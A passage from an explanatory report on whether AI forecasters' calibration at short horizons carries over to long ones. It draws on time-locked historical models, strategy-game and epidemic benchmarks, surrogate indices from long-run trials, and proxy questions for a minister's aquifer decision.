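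Talkie's curve measures the model's surprise at descriptions of events, not how improbable the events themselves were. It therefore doesn't show that the model could forecast fairly well 20 years ahead and hardly at all 40 years ahead. If a 70-byte description of a 1920s event has a surprise of 1 bit per byte, and an equally long description of a 1960s event has 1.5, the second has 35 more bits of surprise. The model therefore gives the second description a probability 34 billion times lower. That doesn't mean the event was 34 billion times less likely, because most of the difference could come from new names and words, and from the many other ways of describing the same event. The curve may level off only because the language of the 1990s would be no less familiar to a reader from 1930 than the language of the 1960s.

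Surprise also can't measure calibration, because all the events on the lists happened. To check whether a model's 10% forecasts are right, an evaluator also needs the cases where the forecast event didn't happen, which should be about 90% of them. A model that assigned false histories as much probability as the true one would produce the same curve.

Leakage may have affected the curve too. The version of talkie in the announcement can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Leakage could therefore have lowered the measured surprise for the 1940s and made the rise in the 1950s look steeper.

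### The missing experiment

None of the four teams reports a test of explicit long-range probabilities. Levine and colleagues plan to measure how forecasting gets worse at longer horizons, and Luo and colleagues suggest forecasting as a use for such models.

In the experiment, an evaluator would ask a time-locked model the same dated questions at several horizons. For example, the evaluator could ask talkie whether the price of wheat would be higher at the end of 1931 than at the end of 1930, then repeat the question for 1935, 1940 and 1960. The model wouldn't need to be good at conversation, because the evaluator could obtain forecasts as Zhang and Stadie did, by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next word. If "Yes" gets 6% and "No" gets 14%, the forecast is 6/(6 + 14), or 30%.

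With a few thousand such questions, the evaluator could measure calibration separately at 1, 5, 10 and 30 years. To test transfer directly, they could relabel the model's probabilities to match the one-year outcomes, as in the ten-district example, and see whether the same correction improved the 30-year forecasts. ChronoGPT could already be tested at the minister's horizon, because the 20-year forecasts of its seven versions from 1999 to 2005 had all come due by the end of 2025.

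The first difficulty is that models trained only on historical text are weak. Old text is scarce and often badly scanned. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, training on ordinary machine transcriptions gave only 30% of the performance of training on human ones. In Luo and colleagues' tests, talkie correctly recalled and dated 35% of events from before its own cutoff, and the best version of TypewriterLM did so for 6%. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can answer questions as a writer of the period would. Models trained only on historical text did best at giving high probabilities to authentic answers but were much worse than commercial models at writing their own.

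A weak model might be unable to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't, even one year ahead. Its calibration at 30 years would then be weak evidence about the calibration of a system that knows far more. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model would be a large improvement, but still far less capable than the systems a minister would consult today.

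Some later text also gets past the filters. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a journal that the library had catalogued under the year its first volume appeared. When they tested for leaks, no historical model could describe more than 0.9% of the events after its cutoff. But a leak can shift a probability even if the model can't describe the event. The few events that leak are also likely to be famous and surprising, so they could have a large effect on 30-year scores. Training a model to hold a conversation adds another risk. Levine and colleagues used modern AI systems to judge talkie's answers, and they accept that this gave it some modern habits.

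Hindsight is hard to keep out of the questions. Someone today who writes questions as if it were 1930 will naturally think of the atomic bomb and the Moon landings, so too many of the answers will be yes. The evaluator could instead generate questions by filling in templates with data from statistical yearbooks published in 1930, much as ForecastBench does with current data. They would need to include data series that later stopped. Paleka and colleagues point out that people stop writing about a company after it closes, so backtests seldom include questions about its later revenue, for which the correct answer is zero. Over 30 years, some countries also cease to exist, and questions about them are left out for the same reason.

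The hardest problem to fix is that there is only one history to test against. Most 30-year questions from 1930 depend partly on the Second World War, so a model that happened to assume a war would look more accurate than one that sensibly gave it a 30% chance. Paleka and colleagues describe the same problem with forecasts that depend on a single election, and recommend testing over several separate periods with different starting dates. ChronoGPT's seven 20-year tests don't meet this standard because they all include the years from 2006 to 2019.

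Since 1900 there have been only four separate 30-year periods, starting in 1900, 1930, 1960 and 1990. With a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes, as in the earlier example, each period provides at most as much information as ten independent questions, so the four together provide at most as much as 40. With 40 independent questions, the observed frequency for 10% forecasts has a standard error of about five percentage points. If events given a 10% chance actually happened 20% of the time, the evaluator would have only a slightly better than even chance of detecting the error. Each period would also need a different model, so the evaluator would have to assume that all four models make the same kinds of errors.

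## Simulated worlds and fast-growing data series

The past contains few separate 30-year periods to test on, but simulated worlds don't have this limit. A computer can simulate many turns or years in minutes, and an evaluator can restart the same world as often as they like. The outcomes are also new, so no model can have read about them in training.

In a simulated world, an evaluator could check a single 10% forecast by rerunning the same starting position 100 times with different random events. If the harm occurred in 30 of the reruns, the forecast was about 20 percentage points too low, which a single real outcome couldn't show. The evaluator could also run the same world with and without a policy to measure its effect, which is what the minister wants to know. Benchmarks that replay real news, such as *FutureSim* (2026), can't do either.

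### A strategy game as a test

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a benchmark based on Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. Computer players play the first 60 turns. A language model then reads a report of about 300 lines on each civilisation's history and current state, and forecasts outcomes at seven horizons, from 30 to 210 turns ahead. For example, it forecasts how many cities a civilisation will have at turn 240 and, in a matching question, whether it will have more than 25.

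When first asked about facts already in the report, nine leading models answered almost perfectly, so misreading the report can't explain most of their forecasting errors. On yes-or-no questions about the future, the models' average Brier score rose from 0.205 at 30 turns to 0.287 at 150 turns, and was 0.264 at 210 turns.

Any excess in a Brier score over 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, must come from miscalibration, because the uncertainty term in the score's decomposition is never more than 0.25 and discrimination can only lower the score. At 150 turns, the models' average miscalibration was therefore at least 0.037, which means their probabilities typically differed from the observed frequencies by at least 19 percentage points. Some of this may be bad luck, because all the questions came from just 11 games. The scores at 30 turns are compatible with either good or bad calibration,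 so they don't show whether calibration got worse with the horizon.

Lee and colleagues also tested how well models forecast the effects of interventions. They copied a saved game, gave one civilisation a republican government or 500 extra gold, and let the computer players continue. All nine models adjusted their forecasts in a helpful direction on average. But Claude Opus 4.5 was much less accurate when forecasting the effects of the change of government, with a Brier score of 0.360, compared with 0.169 for its ordinary forecasts. Its score was 0.165 when a meaningless condition was added to the questions, so the conditional wording did not cause the drop in accuracy.

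This test scored forecasts of the changed game, not of the difference the change made. The researchers suggest repeated reruns as a next step but haven't yet used them to score forecasts.

A game is also a limited stand-in for the world. Freeciv has fixed rules and scripted computer players, whereas real people adapt, as farmers do when they find ways around a pumping limit. Models that did well on the 30-turn questions tended to do well on ForecastBench's real-world data questions, with a rank correlation of 0.63 across 30 models. The correlation was 0.17 for the 150-turn questions and 0.48 for the 210-turn questions.

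### Scoring a range of possible numbers

For questions about a number, the models give five quantiles, called p10, p25, p50, p75 and p90. A p90 of 500 means the forecaster sees a 90% chance that the number will be below 500. If the forecasts are calibrated, about 90% of outcomes fall below their p90 and about 10% fall below their p10. As with yes-or-no forecasts, opposite errors can cancel out in the average (*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, 2026).

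The usual score for such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better. It adds up the Brier scores for the questions "Will the number be below z?" over every possible value of z. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule.

With only a few quantiles, the score can be approximated by giving each one a penalty:

- level × (outcome − quantile), if the outcome is above the quantile
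- (1 − level) × (quantile − outcome), if the outcome is below it

*Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (2026) multiplies each penalty by the distance between the levels on either side, counting 0 and 1 as the ends, and adds up the results. Suppose a system forecasts how much salt a well will contain in 20 years, in milligrams per litre, and the outcome is 250:

| Quantile | Forecast | Penalty | Weight | Contribution |
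|---|---|---|---|---|
| p10 | 100 | 0.10 × 150 = 15 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| p25 | 150 | 0.25 × 100 = 25 | 0.40 | 10 |
| p50 | 200 | 0.50 × 50 = 25 | 0.50 | 12.5 |
| p75 | 300 | 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 | 0.40 | 5 |
| p90 | 500 | 0.10 × 250 = 25 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| CRPS | | | | 37.5 |

If a second system gives the same forecast but with a p90 of 5,000, the penalty for that quantile rises from 25 to 475. This makes the total score four times worse, raising it from 37.5 to 150. The high p90 would have scored better if the salt had reached 5,000, but it improves the score on average only if such outcomes are common enough.

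### Stronger models and longer horizons

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) used the game to test whether more capable models make better forecasts of this kind. They measured capability with an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines scores on many standard benchmarks. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6.

At 30 turns, the more capable models forecast better, with a rank correlation of +0.67 between capability and forecast quality (measured by CRPS) across 28 models. At 210 turns, they tended to forecast worse, with a correlation of −0.42. The 95% confidence interval for that correlation, −0.72 to −0.02, only just excludes zero. Some of the 28 models are near-duplicates, but the negative correlation was stronger, at −0.68, when Merrill and colleagues kept only the most capable model from each of 16 product lines.

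The reversal depended on what the models were forecasting. At 210 turns, the correlation was negative for treasury, territory, population and number of cities, all of which can shrink in a war. It was positive for the number of technologies, which a civilisation can't lose, and for the overall score. Only the treasury result was statistically significant on its own. Treasuries are especially volatile, and 91% of them ended up more than 40% below their peak.

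Most of the decline came from the p90 forecasts. The correlation between capability and forecast quality fell from +0.78 at 30 turns to −0.57 at 210 turns for p90 forecasts, but hardly changed for p10 forecasts. Stronger models raised their p90 forecasts to follow the growth they had seen, and scored much worse when the growth ended.

### Growth that stops

This matters more at long horizons. If 50 people a day are catching a disease and the number doubles every ten days, it will reach 400 a day after 30 days and, if the same growth continues, over 100 million a day after 210. A forecaster who hasn't noticed the doubling will be too low at 30 days, but one who keeps extending it will be far too high at 210.

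To test this explanation, Merrill and colleagues generated 50 artificial epidemics with a standard model that divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Each day's new infections are

transmission rate × susceptible × infected ÷ population

In a simulated epidemic, nearly everyone is susceptible at first, so infections grow by a roughly constant percentage a day. Between days 70 and 149, a public health measure cuts the transmission rate by 30% to 70%, and cases eventually fall. The language models received the numbers for the first 60 days, without any label, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models tended to forecast worse (the correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.62).

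The researchers repeated the test with series that still dropped suddenly but grew by a steady amount instead of a steady percentage. The correlation was +0.61, and it was +0.70 in a version where the drop was permanent. So the combination of accelerating growth and a later break puts stronger models at a disadvantage, while sudden drops alone do not. The researchers didn't test accelerating growth that never breaks, where the bold forecasts would presumably have been right.

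Capable models differ from weak ones in many ways, so the researchers also compared four versions of Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta. Two had 70 billion parameters and two had 405 billion. One version of each size had only learned to continue text, while the other had further training to follow instructions. These are the median CRPS values for the artificial epidemics at 210 days:

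| Size | Text continuation only | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 190 | 230 |
| 405 billion parameters | 680 | 23,000 |

Larger size and further training each made the forecasts worse, and together they made them much worse. On the steadily growing series, all four medians were between 5 and 7. At 70 billion parameters, further training barely changed the median, but it made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of the epidemics. The models forecast by continuing a bare list of numbers, without instructions. This is an unusual way to use a model trained to follow instructions, so the result may not carry over to ordinary forecasting requests.

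### Measles, COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation

Merrill and colleagues found the same reversal in real data, again giving the models unlabelled numbers:

| Data | Series | Horizon | Correlation of capability with forecast quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measles in American states, 1928–1962 | 1,339 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| Measles in American states, 1928–1962 | 1,339 | 16 weeks | −0.42 |
| COVID-19 cases by country | 60 | Up to 210 days | −0.54 |
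| American house prices from the end of 2005 | 19 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices during hyperinflation | 12 | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |

The last three sets can't show how often stronger models would do worse in practice, because the researchers chose them knowing that the growth trend had broken. If they had chosen house prices from 1995, following the trend might have worked well. The measles data are better evidence because they include every usable season before the vaccine, mild or severe. But each series starts as cases begin to rise, and measles seasons always end, so forecasters who expect a reversal still have an advantage.

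Influenza showed no reversal. The correlation was +0.14 in recent American data and +0.22 in historical epidemics, and neither was statistically significant. The researchers had predicted that the effect needs faster growth than influenza usually has, so the result supports their explanation, though the historical test included only seven models.

One objection is that anyone asking for a forecast would say what the numbers are. When the researchers named the country and starting date for the COVID-19 series, the correlation went from −0.49 to +0.39. But the models' training data almost certainly covered the pandemic, so the change may come from memorized outcomes. Naming the city also removed the reversal for house prices, and the same caveat applies there.

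The measles test is cleaner because it gave the models no clue that could help them recall the actual outcome. The researchers added one sentence saying that the series showed a communicable disease, without naming the disease, the state or the year. With that sentence, the correlation went from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks, but only from −0.49 to −0.39 at 12 weeks. Information about the subject therefore helped, at least at the longest horizon.

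Naming the country made no difference to the hyperinflation results, even though four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly what was happening to each economy. One Claude Opus 4.6 forecast for Brazil mentioned that a currency reform could stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its median was about seven million times too high. A general warning that the trend might not continue weakened the house-price result but had little effect on the COVID-19 and hyperinflation results.

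The researchers also set the models to reason as little as possible in most of the tests on real and artificial series, but more reasoning might not have helped much. In the game, the 11 models that reasoned by default had a correlation of −0.56 at 210 turns, no better than the −0.42 for all models. Rerunning three leading models on 300 measles series with extended reasoning hardly changed the long-range results.

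The minister would tell an AI system what it was forecasting, so the tests on unlabeled numbers probably overstate his risk. A system that knows it is forecasting salt in a coastal well also knows that the well is unlikely to become saltier than the sea. But the models in the game had a detailed, labeled report, and the stronger ones still did worse at 210 turns.

### How yes/no questions hid the problem

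More capable models did better on the game's yes-or-no questions, with a correlation of +0.45 across 27 models. To check whether the question format was responsible, Merrill and colleagues converted quantile forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts for the four quantities that can shrink, computing the probability that each would exceed its median outcome. The Brier scores of these yes-or-no forecasts had a correlation of +0.50 with capability, while the CRPS of the original quantile forecasts had a correlation of −0.51.

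The salt example shows how this can happen. Both systems have a p75 of 300, so both give a 25% chance that the salt will exceed 300. They get the same Brier score on that question, although one has a p90 of 500 and the other 5,000, because the score doesn't depend on how far above the threshold a forecast extends. On the measles data, the researchers tried nine thresholds, from low to high case counts, and stronger models scored better at every one.

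Benchmarks with only yes-or-no questions, such as ForecastBench, would therefore miss this failure. Whether it matters depends on the decision. If the minister wants the probability that salt will pass a legal limit, the yes-or-no results are more relevant, and stronger models do better on those. But a forecast ten times too high could be very expensive if he has to decide how large a desalination plant to build.

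### Did the stronger models have worse calibration?

A correlation across models can't show whether any one model's calibration lasts from short horizons to long ones. More direct evidence comes from how often outcomes fell below the stated quantiles. An appendix to Merrill and colleagues' paper gives these averages across models, for the four quantities in the game that can shrink and for measles:

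| Quantile | Share below it if calibrated | Game, 210 turns | Measles, 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| p50 | 50% | 44% | 10% |
| p90 | 90% | 61% | 21% |

These forecasts were badly calibrated. For measles, about four in five outcomes exceeded the forecasts' 90th percentile, when only one in ten should have. The forecasts were usually too low, but the stronger models made their worst errors by forecasting far too high.

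More capable models were better calibrated at the p90, since the share of outcomes below it tended to be closer to the correct 90%. The correlation between capability and that share was +0.53 in the game and +0.54 for measles. Their CRPS was still worse because it depends on the size of an error as well as its direction. If the outcome is 400 cases, a p90 of 300 is too low and has a penalty of 90, while a p90 of 100,000 is high enough but has a penalty of 9,960.

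By the definition of calibration used here, the paper's figures show that stronger models were better calibrated at this quantile, although the paper describes them as miscalibrating the upper tail. Some of their forecasts were so high that their overall scores suffered. An evaluator who checked only calibration would therefore prefer the stronger models, even though the weaker ones had better CRPS.

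The figures in the table cover only long horizons, so they don't show whether calibration was any better at short ones. However, Lee and colleagues report that the share of treasury outcomes below the stated p10 rose as the horizon lengthened, reaching about 50% at 180 to 210 turns, when it should have stayed at 10%. This is evidence against transfer from short horizons to long ones, but only for one volatile quantity in 11 games. The models also had no record of earlier games from which to estimate how often treasuries collapse.

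Calibration does not always get worse as the forecast horizon grows. *Morpheus-2.0* (2026) describes a specialised model for data series. In its best-calibrated version, the ranges that should contain 80% of outcomes contained 76.9% at short horizons and 73.8% at long ones. An AI weather model in *Controllable Probabilistic Forecasting with Stochastic Decomposition Layers* (2025) was overconfident in the first hours but well calibrated after five to ten days. These results are only weak evidence about a language model's 20-year forecasts, but they show that an evaluator can't assume whether calibration will improve or worsen at longer horizons.

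### Fitting a model on short runs

If short-run data are a poor guide to the long run, an evaluator might try to correct the forecasts by refitting them on longer runs. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested a version of this idea in groups of 16 or 64 language-model agents. Each agent agrees or disagrees with a statement, and each round it learns something about the others' opinions and may change its own.

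Running such groups is expensive, so Itkin fitted a small statistical model to predict each agent's next opinion. He then fed the model's predictions back into it to forecast the group's average opinion. He calls the fitting "calibration", but it doesn't involve comparing stated probabilities with frequencies. He fitted one version to runs of three rounds and the other to new runs of 12 rounds, then used both to forecast further 12-round runs on the same four statements.

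For agents based on the Qwen language model, refitting the simplest version on longer runs clearly improved predictions of the next opinion. The average log loss, where lower is better, fell from 0.28 to 0.17. But the error in the group forecast rose from 0.17 to 0.22 on a scale from −1 to 1, or from about 8 to 11 percentage points in the share of agents who agree. The test used only four statements, so this increase could easily be due to chance. For agents based on the Gemma language model, neither change was statistically clear. The study therefore provides no evidence that refitting on longer runs improved long-range forecasts, but it is too small to rule out a benefit.

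Itkin also gives an exact example of something short runs can't reveal. Some versions of the small model use both an agent's initial opinion and its opinion two rounds earlier. During the first three updates these are the same, because the model fills in the missing history with the initial opinion. If only one influences the agent, three-round data can't show which, however many runs there are. From the fourth update on, the two can differ, and small models that fitted the short runs equally well may make different forecasts.

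Corrections that work on one set of long runs may also fail on the next. One of the small models used the round number as an input but had been fitted only on the first three rounds. For later forecasts, holding that number at the highest value used in fitting cut the squared error for Qwen from 0.33 to 0.19 on 19 statements. Itkin could not confirm the improvement on 24 new statements.

A simpler approach did better on the new statements. For each group, Itkin used three observed rounds to estimate only the chance that an agent who agreed would still agree in the next round and the chance that one who disagreed would switch. For Qwen, this rule forecast the following three rounds with a squared error of 0.014, compared with 0.144 for a more elaborate model that he had adjusted using the same observed rounds.

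## Early measurements as proxies for long-run effects

An evaluator can look for an early measurement that has correlated with the late outcome in the past, instead of extrapolating early results by formula. Statisticians call such a measurement a surrogate. Doctors might use tumour size after an operation to estimate how long the patient will live. The minister could measure the salt in coastal monitoring wells two years after farms start to pump more, and use it to estimate the damage by year 20.

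Researchers use surrogates mainly to estimate effects, which is what the minister is asking about. When a trial has run long enough, they can compare the estimate based on the surrogate with the observed long-run effect.

### Estimating earnings from test scores

In 2019 Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining many early measurements into a surrogate index, a single prediction of the late outcome. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) explains the method in three stages.

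Suppose a charity has run a randomised trial of tutoring for eight-year-olds and wants to know how it will affect their earnings at 30. So far it has only their test scores and school attendance at age ten. It first needs an older dataset that records scores and attendance at ten, and earnings at 30, for the same people. A regression on these data might give

predicted earnings = $5,000 + $200 × test score + $150 × attendance

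where scores run from 0 to 100 and attendance is the percentage of school days. The charity then puts the children from its own trial into this formula, and finally subtracts the average prediction for the untutored children from the average for the tutored ones:

| | Average test score | Average attendance | Predicted earnings at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutored | 56 | 92% | $30,000 |
| Not tutored | 50 | 90% | $28,500 |
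| Difference | 6 | 2 points | $1,500 |

The estimated effect is $1,500 a year, and the estimate is available 20 years before anyone can measure the real effect. The formula may predict any one child's earnings poorly, but errors that affect both groups equally cancel out. The estimate can be more precise than one based on real earnings, because it leaves out luck between the ages of 10 and 30 that has nothing to do with tutoring.

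### The assumptions

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. The treated and untreated groups must be alike at the start, which randomisation ensures. Once the surrogates are known, knowing who got the treatment must not help predict the late outcome any further. And the relation between surrogates and outcome must be the same in the new trial as in the old data.

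A little algebra shows what happens when the last two fail. Take test scores alone. Let b be the extra earnings that go with each extra point in the old data, β the extra earnings that a point actually causes for the children in the trial, Δ the effect of tutoring on scores, and d any effect of tutoring on earnings that doesn't run through scores. The index estimates bΔ, but the true effect is βΔ + d, so

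error = (b − β)Δ − d

If each extra test point predicts $200 more in earnings (b) and tutoring raises scores by 6 points (Δ), the index gives a gain of $1,200. If tutoring also makes children more confident, and this separately adds $500 to their earnings (d), the index is $500 too low. If rich parents raise both scores and earnings, a point might be associated with $200 but cause only $120, which would make the index $480 too high. The index would also be too high if employers paid less for these skills in 20 years than they did when the old data were collected.

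*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that this kind of confounding is a problem even when the treatment acts only through the surrogates. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes another reason the index can be too high. If schools used to give scholarships to children with high scores, the effect of scores estimated by the regression will include that of the scholarships, so the index will overestimate the effect of a new programme whose pupils won't get scholarships.

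### When the sign is wrong

The index can also make a harmful treatment look helpful, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Suppose a school raises scores six points by drilling pupils for the test, but drops other lessons that would have added $1,500 to their earnings. Even if each point is worth $200, the true effect is a loss of $300 ($1,200 − $1,500), while the index shows a gain of $1,200. Test scores were a good surrogate in the old data, where nobody had been drilled.

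*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Facebook switched off some of the quality terms in its ranking of posts, including one aimed at clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw around 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else.

The minister could be misled in the same way if he used harvests as his surrogate. In old data, good harvests probably correlate with prosperous farms 20 years later. Extra pumping would raise harvests at once, but might do so by using up the fresh water that later harvests need.

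### How often early results mislead online platforms

Sigerson and colleagues' paper came out of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Large platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year, most for only a few weeks, and have to guess the effects over six months or more. Most participants thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs, and that the public literature overstates how often they do because such cases make interesting stories. The exceptions they named were changes to content quality, games that push players hard to spend money, and some pricing experiments.

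Changes in the size of an effect are more common. When Pinterest added notification badges, daily use rose by 7% at first, but the effect later shrank to 2.5%. At Pandora, a music service, the effects of showing more or fewer ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Pandora's data also show the risk of confounding, because estimates of the long-run effects from non-experimental data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

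Participants found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early effect on the same measure they cared about later. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data would have agreed with decisions based on two months in 95% of 200 experiments. That figure overstates how well early data predict later results, because most experiments find nothing worth launching at either date. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports that 79% of the changes a surrogate index would have approved also had a significant positive effect at two months, and that the index would have approved 65% of all the changes with such an effect. If 10% of all changes had such an effect, these figures would produce agreement in about 95% of experiments, but a manager who never launched anything would still agree with the two-month decisions in 90%.

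*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a clearer success. It compared actual revenue over 18 months with what a surrogate index had predicted. From the second month on, the index's estimates of the effect could not be distinguished from the real one. But 18 months is much shorter than 20 years, and a platform can refit its index on thousands of earlier experiments, while the minister has none.

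### Nine long-run trials

Bernard and colleagues tested the method over longer periods, using nine randomised trials from Latin America, South Asia and East Africa. The programmes included cash transfers, psychotherapy and deworming, and the last surveys took place 5 to 20 years after treatment. The researchers hid the late outcomes, learned from the untreated group how early outcomes predict late ones, and used the index to estimate the late effects. They then compared these estimates with the effects the trials had found.

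All ten versions of the index underestimated the effect on average, by between 0.049 and 0.069 standard deviations of the outcome. (Dividing by the standard deviation puts income, height and other outcomes on one scale.) The average true effect was 0.105, so the index found only about half of it. The shortfall was statistically significant for seven of the ten versions. It was worst for large effects. On average, the index estimated a true effect of 0.3 at about 0.09, though noise in the trials' own results may account for part of that gap.

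The main cause was probably missing surrogates. A programme that works partly through something the early surveys didn't measure, such as a child's social skills, has a positive d, which the index leaves out. Bernard and colleagues also blame faults in the prediction model. Adding background information such as parents' education made the shortfall larger, although it should have reduced confounding. They think confounding had been pushing the estimates up, which hid part of the shortfall. If they are right, the simpler versions did better only because two errors partly cancelled, which can't be relied on to happen with other data.

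Bernard and colleagues found no sign that indexes that predicted late outcomes more accurately in the old dataset had less bias, so checking predictive accuracy there may not help in choosing an index. An AI system could therefore be excellent at predicting which wells will turn salty and still be wrong about how much difference the pumping makes. They found some evidence that the bias was smaller for simpler programmes, but it was unclear whether it grows with the horizon.

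Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. This seems too generous for any single decision. In one of the best versions of their index, the errors averaged −0.050, with a standard deviation of 0.089. If the errors follow a bell curve, nearly three in ten estimates are too high.

The index also gave standard errors about half as large as those from the real long-run outcomes. Small standard errors combined with a bias produce overconfidence. If an estimate has a standard error of 0.03 and a bias of −0.05, its 95% confidence interval contains the truth only about 62% of the time. An AI system that turned such estimates into probabilities without allowing for the bias would be badly calibrated.

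The missing-surrogate problem is worse for the minister than it was in most of these trials. A cash grant arrives once, and its later effects plausibly come from what it changed early on, whereas farms would go on pumping every year. Tran et al. (2024) argue in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* that a continuing treatment always acts directly on the late outcome, so the surrogacy assumption can't reasonably hold. Salt levels in year 2 reflect only two years of pumping, so an index built on them would tend to miss the harm done in the other 18 years.

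### How uncertainty grows over 20 years

*Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, Bernard's follow-up for Rethink Priorities, used eight of the nine trials to estimate how quickly the noise in these predictions grows with the length of the forecast. He compared predictions of the same result from different amounts of data. For example, he could predict the ten-year effect of deworming on income from two years of data (an eight-year forecast) or from six (a four-year forecast). Because both forecasts are of the same result, easy long-range questions can't distort the comparison the way they did on PredictionBook.

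Between 1 and 20 years, the noise grew fairly gradually and roughly in a straight line, although the data could easily have missed a curve. To see what this means for a decision, Bernard considered someone who expects no effect before seeing any evidence. This person should multiply the predicted effect by

V / (V + noise)

where V is the variance of the effects they thought possible beforehand, and the noise is the variance of the prediction's error. The noisier the prediction, the closer the result stays to zero.

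Bernard extended the line far beyond his data to estimate when this multiplier falls to 10%. His estimate is 561 years in the summary but 1,600 in the introduction, which suggests that the extrapolation is unreliable. The discrepancy matters less within the range of the data. The summary's figures imply that the noise reaches about a third of V after 20 years, so the multiplier would still be about 76%.

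This is among the more encouraging evidence on long horizons, but it has two large gaps. First, Rethink Priorities subtracted the average bias, which was about half the size of the effect, before measuring the noise. That is possible only when the late outcomes are known. Second, only one of the eight trials, on deworming in Kenya, ran for more than 12 years, so the part of the line beyond that point depends on a single programme.

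### How well people predict long-run effects

Bernard also wanted to know how well people make such predictions, and he explains his design on a Manifund funding page, *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*. He found seven trials that had published early results, typically after two years, and were about to produce results from years 5 to 10. Someone who predicts the year-10 result from the year-2 result is making something like an eight-year forecast, but it can be scored within months.

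This clever shortcut could also be used with AI systems, but it is slightly easier than a real eight-year forecast. Although the participants could not know what had happened in the trial, they knew about events in the world since, including any recession or epidemic that might have affected the results.

The resulting paper, *Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects*, appeared as a preprint in January 2024. In it, 511 people made 25,980 forecasts of short-run and long-run effects. They fell into three groups:

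| Group | Against lay people | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced forecasters | More accurate | Overconfident, but the best of the three |
| Academics | More accurate | Overconfident |
| Lay people | | Overconfident |

Experienced forecasters also beat academics on the main measure, a log score that covers the whole range of effects each person thought possible. When Bernard scored only central estimates, the two groups did not differ significantly, so the forecasters' advantage came from having a better idea of how wrong they might be. He recruited fewer than the 30 forecasters he had hoped for, which makes the comparison less certain than the total of 511 suggests.

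Neither group consistently beat simple benchmarks. Averaging many people's forecasts helped, but giving participants advice on good forecasting, details of the programme or information about the local setting did not.

One of Bernard's two original aims was to measure how accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens. Neither the paper's abstract nor his report to his funders on Manifund gives a figure for this, and both concentrate on who forecasts best. Without that figure, we can't attribute the forecasters' overconfidence to the long horizon, because they may have been just as overconfident about the short-run effects. The 25,980 forecasts also cover only seven trials, so they contain far less information about horizons than a sample of that size normally would.

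People's forecasts of research results also tend to be too high. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed all 100 projects that researchers had posted on a public prediction platform between 2020 and 2024, 66 of which had results available. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but their average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. *Long Run Effects of Aid*, by Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, revisits a village development programme in Sierra Leone 11 years after it began. The programme had produced large and lasting gains in local public goods, but local policymakers had expected even more.

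People tend to overestimate effects, while the surrogate index underestimated them. Averaging the two would be a mistake, because the errors have different causes and need not be the same size. A minister should probably still lower a confident forecast of a policy's benefits if it comes from the officials who will run the policy.

Researchers have begun to set AI systems similar questions. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) turns the public plans of 39 studies, nearly all randomised, into questions about the size of the effect. It selects studies partly by when their results first became public, which helps guard against leakage. The same approach would work for trials whose long-run results are still to come, and could compare an AI system's calibration at two years with its calibration at ten.

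### Choosing early questions about a single outcome

A surrogate index needs an old dataset, and some outcomes don't have one. Nobody has a large set of records on earlier AI catastrophes, for example, or on aquifers like the minister's. Forecasters can instead use a proxy question, which resolves early and should bear on the later outcome, but they have to judge for themselves how closely the two are related.

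Suppose an AI system gives a 10% chance that salt will ruin the wells within 20 years. The minister could ask whether the salt front will pass a marker halfway to the farms within two years. The system thinks the chance of this is 60% if the wells are going to be ruined and 10% if they aren't. The overall chance of a yes is then

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15

By Bayes' rule, a yes should raise the long-run probability to 0.06/0.15, or 40%. A no should lower it to 0.04/0.85, or 4.7%. Here is how this question compares with two others:

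| Early question | Chance of yes if wells will be ruined | Chance of yes if not | Long-run risk after yes | Long-run risk after no | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will salt pass the halfway marker within two years? | 60% | 10% | 40% | 4.7% | 0.0159 |
| Will the water table fall below a set mark this summer? | 55% | 50% | 10.9% | 9.1% | 0.0001 |
| Will salt reach a farm's well within two years? | 5% | 0.1% | 85% | 9.6% | 0.0033 |

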